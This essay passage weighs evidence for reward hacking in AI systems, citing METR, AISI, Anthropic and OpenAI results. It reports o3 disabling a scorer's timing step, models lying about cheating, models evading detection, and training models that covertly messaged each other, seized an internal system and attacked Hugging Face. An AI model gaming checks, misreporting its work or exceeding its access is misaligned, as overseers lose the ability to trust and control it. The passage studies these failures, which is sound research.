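Branwen would rather people stopped telling the tank story, partly because it suggests that AI fails in amusing ways that are easy to diagnose. True stories could replace it. In one, Thomas Dietterich's research group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and found that their program was classifying them by the pattern of bubbles. But better photographs would fix both the insect program and the fictional tank detector. Branwen worries more about wrong rewards, which no amount of data can fix and which a better algorithm optimizes more effectively. The search for a true tank story also produced a list of real reward hacks,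 which Krakovna used in compiling her own list.

The drone story spread faster and was discredited sooner. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that destroyed missile sites. Verdict quoted him as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed its operator when the operator told it to hold fire. In the version that spread on social media, the air force then trained the drone not to attack people, and it destroyed the communications tower instead.

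Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton retracted his account, saying that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The air force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run one "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

Like the Bombay government's prediction about cobra breeding, this may be perfectly sensible, but it isn't evidence that anything happened.

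### How Hadshar graded the evidence in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines the argument that AI systems with the wrong goals will seek power and permanently take control from people. It draws on published research, a new database of examples, and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of whom were sceptics.

Hadshar called the evidence for specification gaming strong. She considered the evidence more speculative for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. For power-seeking, she found strong theoretical arguments but no convincing example outside toy environments.

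The high grade for specification gaming applies only to the evidence that it exists. Most of the clear cases came from toy environments, and none was catastrophic. Hadshar pointed out that a wrong goal could cause a large disaster only if it were subtle enough for people to deploy the system in an important role and then diverged extremely from what they wanted. The boat doesn't meet the first condition, because its failure was too obvious for anyone to deploy it in such a role.

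One of her real-world cases looks more like an institutional failure than a clever exploit. A healthcare system in use in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system exploited no loophole and predicted costs as it was built to, but cost was the wrong proxy for illness.

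Hadshar also cited human cases, and called such dynamics "widespread" in social systems. For examples, she referred readers to John and colleagues' table of failed proxies. The table can't show how common such failures are, but her grade for AI systems doesn't depend on it. Human comparisons mattered more to the argument about power-seeking, where the evidence from AI systems was thinnest. One interviewee said that people can already observe some of these effects in "human systems and corporations".

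### What METR found in 2025

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, provided much better evidence two years later in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The article focuses on o3, an OpenAI model that METR tested on software and AI research tasks. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the instructions clear and the scoring hard to cheat, so it had not chosen them to provoke reward hacking.

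In one task, o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. Its code searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. The code also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure time properly, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

The measured rate of reward hacking by o3 depends heavily on which tasks are counted. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the gap between HCAST and RE-Bench arose partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

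The low figure is probably too low. METR compared its two ways of finding hacks on runs by an older model. An AI monitor found four cases, and a check for suspiciously high scores found three, two of which the monitor also found. If the monitor usually catches two-thirds of hacks, there were about six cases in all, and the HCAST rate should be about 1%. This estimate is very rough because there were so few cases, and any hacks that neither method could recognise would raise it further.

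METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat on one of the tasks where it often did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, reprints the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was still 80% when the instructions added "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when they asked o3 to use methods the designer probably intended. Chance could easily produce these differences in samples of 20, so the safest reading is that none of the requests helped much.

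After o3 planned the timer trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The boat-race agent, by contrast, had no concept of a race. For some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted, and a "no" given afterwards doesn't prove that the same judgement played any part in its choice. Still, Baker and colleagues used the Hanoi rats to support the claim that intelligence does not prevent reward hacking, and o3 is a better existence proof of that claim because it is the kind of system the argument is about.

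The people who tried METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. In rare cases, people did something simpler, such as starting their clock late. Someone who judged people by the stories of nails and rat tails would probably have expected more cheating.

### When reward hacking spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a model information about ways of cheating, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew the model could exploit. This design made hacking very likely, so the experiment can't show how often hacking arises.

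Examples from AI systems can show how learning to hack affects a system's other behaviour. Rogero summarises results in which learning to hack drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*, worked better. This is odd if the harm comes simply from pursuing a bad proxy, because only the instructions change, not the proxy or the hack. Nobody understands very well why the method works, and later research has found gaps in it.

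The stories about institutions offer little guidance on whether gaming a target leads to other misconduct. For example, there are no reports that the rat farmers who cheated the bounty later sabotaged the sewers. Historians can find out whether people who gamed a target also misbehaved in other ways, but they can't observe how the same people would have behaved without the target.

### Rates from 2026

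By 2026 several organisations were publishing rates for newer models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking exercises with clear rules, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. Rogero also collects results from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and from Transluce, a research group that examined transcripts of real coding sessions.

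| Date | Models and tasks | Share with gaming | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o3, software tasks | 0.7% of runs | Built to resist cheating |
| June 2025 | o3, AI research tasks | about 30% of runs | Model could read the scoring code |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Several models, tasks that take people over eight hours | at least 16% of apparent successes | Chosen for difficulty |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilding a program without its source code | about 80% of attempts | Early version of a very hard task |
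| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, software fixes | 63% of successes | Known solutions within reach |
| July 2026 | Five models, hacking exercises | 8% to 14% of runs | Clear rules |
| August 2026 | Various coding agents, real sessions | nearly 2%, counting only severe cases | Ordinary use |

Many of these testers chose tasks near the limit of what models could do, where the incentive to cheat is strongest, though none set out to provoke cheating. The last row comes closest to a base rate for ordinary use. It covers flagrant or highly consequential cases of lying about success or weakening oversight, and Transluce found that milder cases were much more common.

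The percentages can't be averaged because they measure different things. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, 50 look successful, and 8 of those 50 involve cheating. The rate among apparent successes is 16%. If the agent also tried to cheat in 12 of the failures, the rate among all attempts is 20%.

Examples from AI systems depend on what counts as cheating. An AI model that Cursor used as an auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of its successes. A programmer who did this at work would probably be praised for saving time. Retrieving the solution ruins a test meant to measure whether the model can work it out itself, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would betray a user.

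METR had an even worse measurement problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it caught cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) put this at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

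This supports Reed's version of the argument, in which a system is less capable than its scores suggest. It also makes it harder to tell when a model has become dangerous. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks.

The strangest incidents came from tests that went wrong or allowed more than usual. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes an exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. In August, AISI reported on 122 runs with internet access and misuse filters switched off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that models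 went outside their instructions in 10 of these runs, and that one model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Because the conditions were deliberately permissive, 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

### Which premises the tests support

The results support premise 2, that pressure makes a proxy diverge from the true goal, more directly than any story about an institution. Researchers can see the score, the task and the trick the system used, so they don't have to guess at anyone's motives. Writers no longer need the nail factory story to support this premise, except to explain the idea to readers unfamiliar with code.

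The tests support one part of premise 3 better than the other. As models have become more capable, they have clearly found more elaborate hacks, but it is much less clear whether they hack more often. AISI's cheating figures for three successive OpenAI models, as reported by The Decoder, were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, which shows no upward trend. AISI also found no link between cheating and capability. Of the studies that Rogero compares, two found that more capable models generally hacked more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found that more capable models hacked less.

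Even if a model's rate of cheating stays constant, it could do more damage by cheating more skilfully, as CyberScoop noted in its account of AISI's work. Hadshar cites more direct evidence from an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents given a flawed reward departed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly.

The tests don't directly support premise 4, that a capable enough optimiser makes the loss catastrophic. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because the faulty programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, but that outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

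An incident at OpenAI that summer, which Rogero recounts from a talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, came closer. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control of it. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. The company then revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found a new way to communicate. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

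Instrumental convergence predicts something like this, since the models gained access they weren't supposed to have because it helped them score. They don't seem to have been seeking control for any longer-term purpose, and the harm was far from catastrophic. But the case counts against the view that developers will always correct such problems in time. OpenAI had every reason to look for the problem, yet it found out because something broke.

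Visible cheating may even be less worrying than its absence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared so much of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, and wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Asking the models isn't a solution, since they did not consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Premise 5 therefore remains partly untested, because no one can tell from the number of detected hacks how many went undetected.

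### Where people still turn to institutions

A laboratory test usually lasts hours or days, and the most serious harm it can measure is to a score, a computer or perhaps another company's website. It can't show what happens to a country whose police, banks and hospitals pursue slightly wrong measures for twenty years. Christiano's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* are about this kind of change, so their supporters still use rentier states, tobacco companies and bureaucracies as examples.

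The human stories have some advantages over the AI examples because they cover decades and include people who noticed the problem and struggled to correct it, as at Wells Fargo. An AI test normally ends when the tester finds the hack, so it doesn't show what happens afterward, which is the most interesting part of the human stories.

The human stories are limited as evidence about AI because every institution in them was staffed by people, who got tired, talked to newspapers and retired. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's statement that agents cheated in ways "that we believe humans would not consider". The history of human cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how AI systems cheat, even if it is a fair guide to how slowly organisations respond.

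Some longer-run effects have begun to appear in AI development. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model it had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it produced more of these answers, which OpenAI then used to train the next models. Careless methods spread through Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories in a similar way. Goblins are easy to notice, but a slight tendency to flatter voters, or to rate some patients as healthier than they are, could pass through the same loop for much longer before anyone noticed.

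To measure effects on that scale, researchers would have to study institutions that use AI rather than AI systems alone. The comparison between English and Welsh waiting times is a reasonable model. If some hospitals hand decisions to AI systems years before others do, researchers could compare the two groups on outcomes that no system is rewarded for improving, such as deaths. They would need to choose those outcomes before seeing the results and keep them out of the training data.
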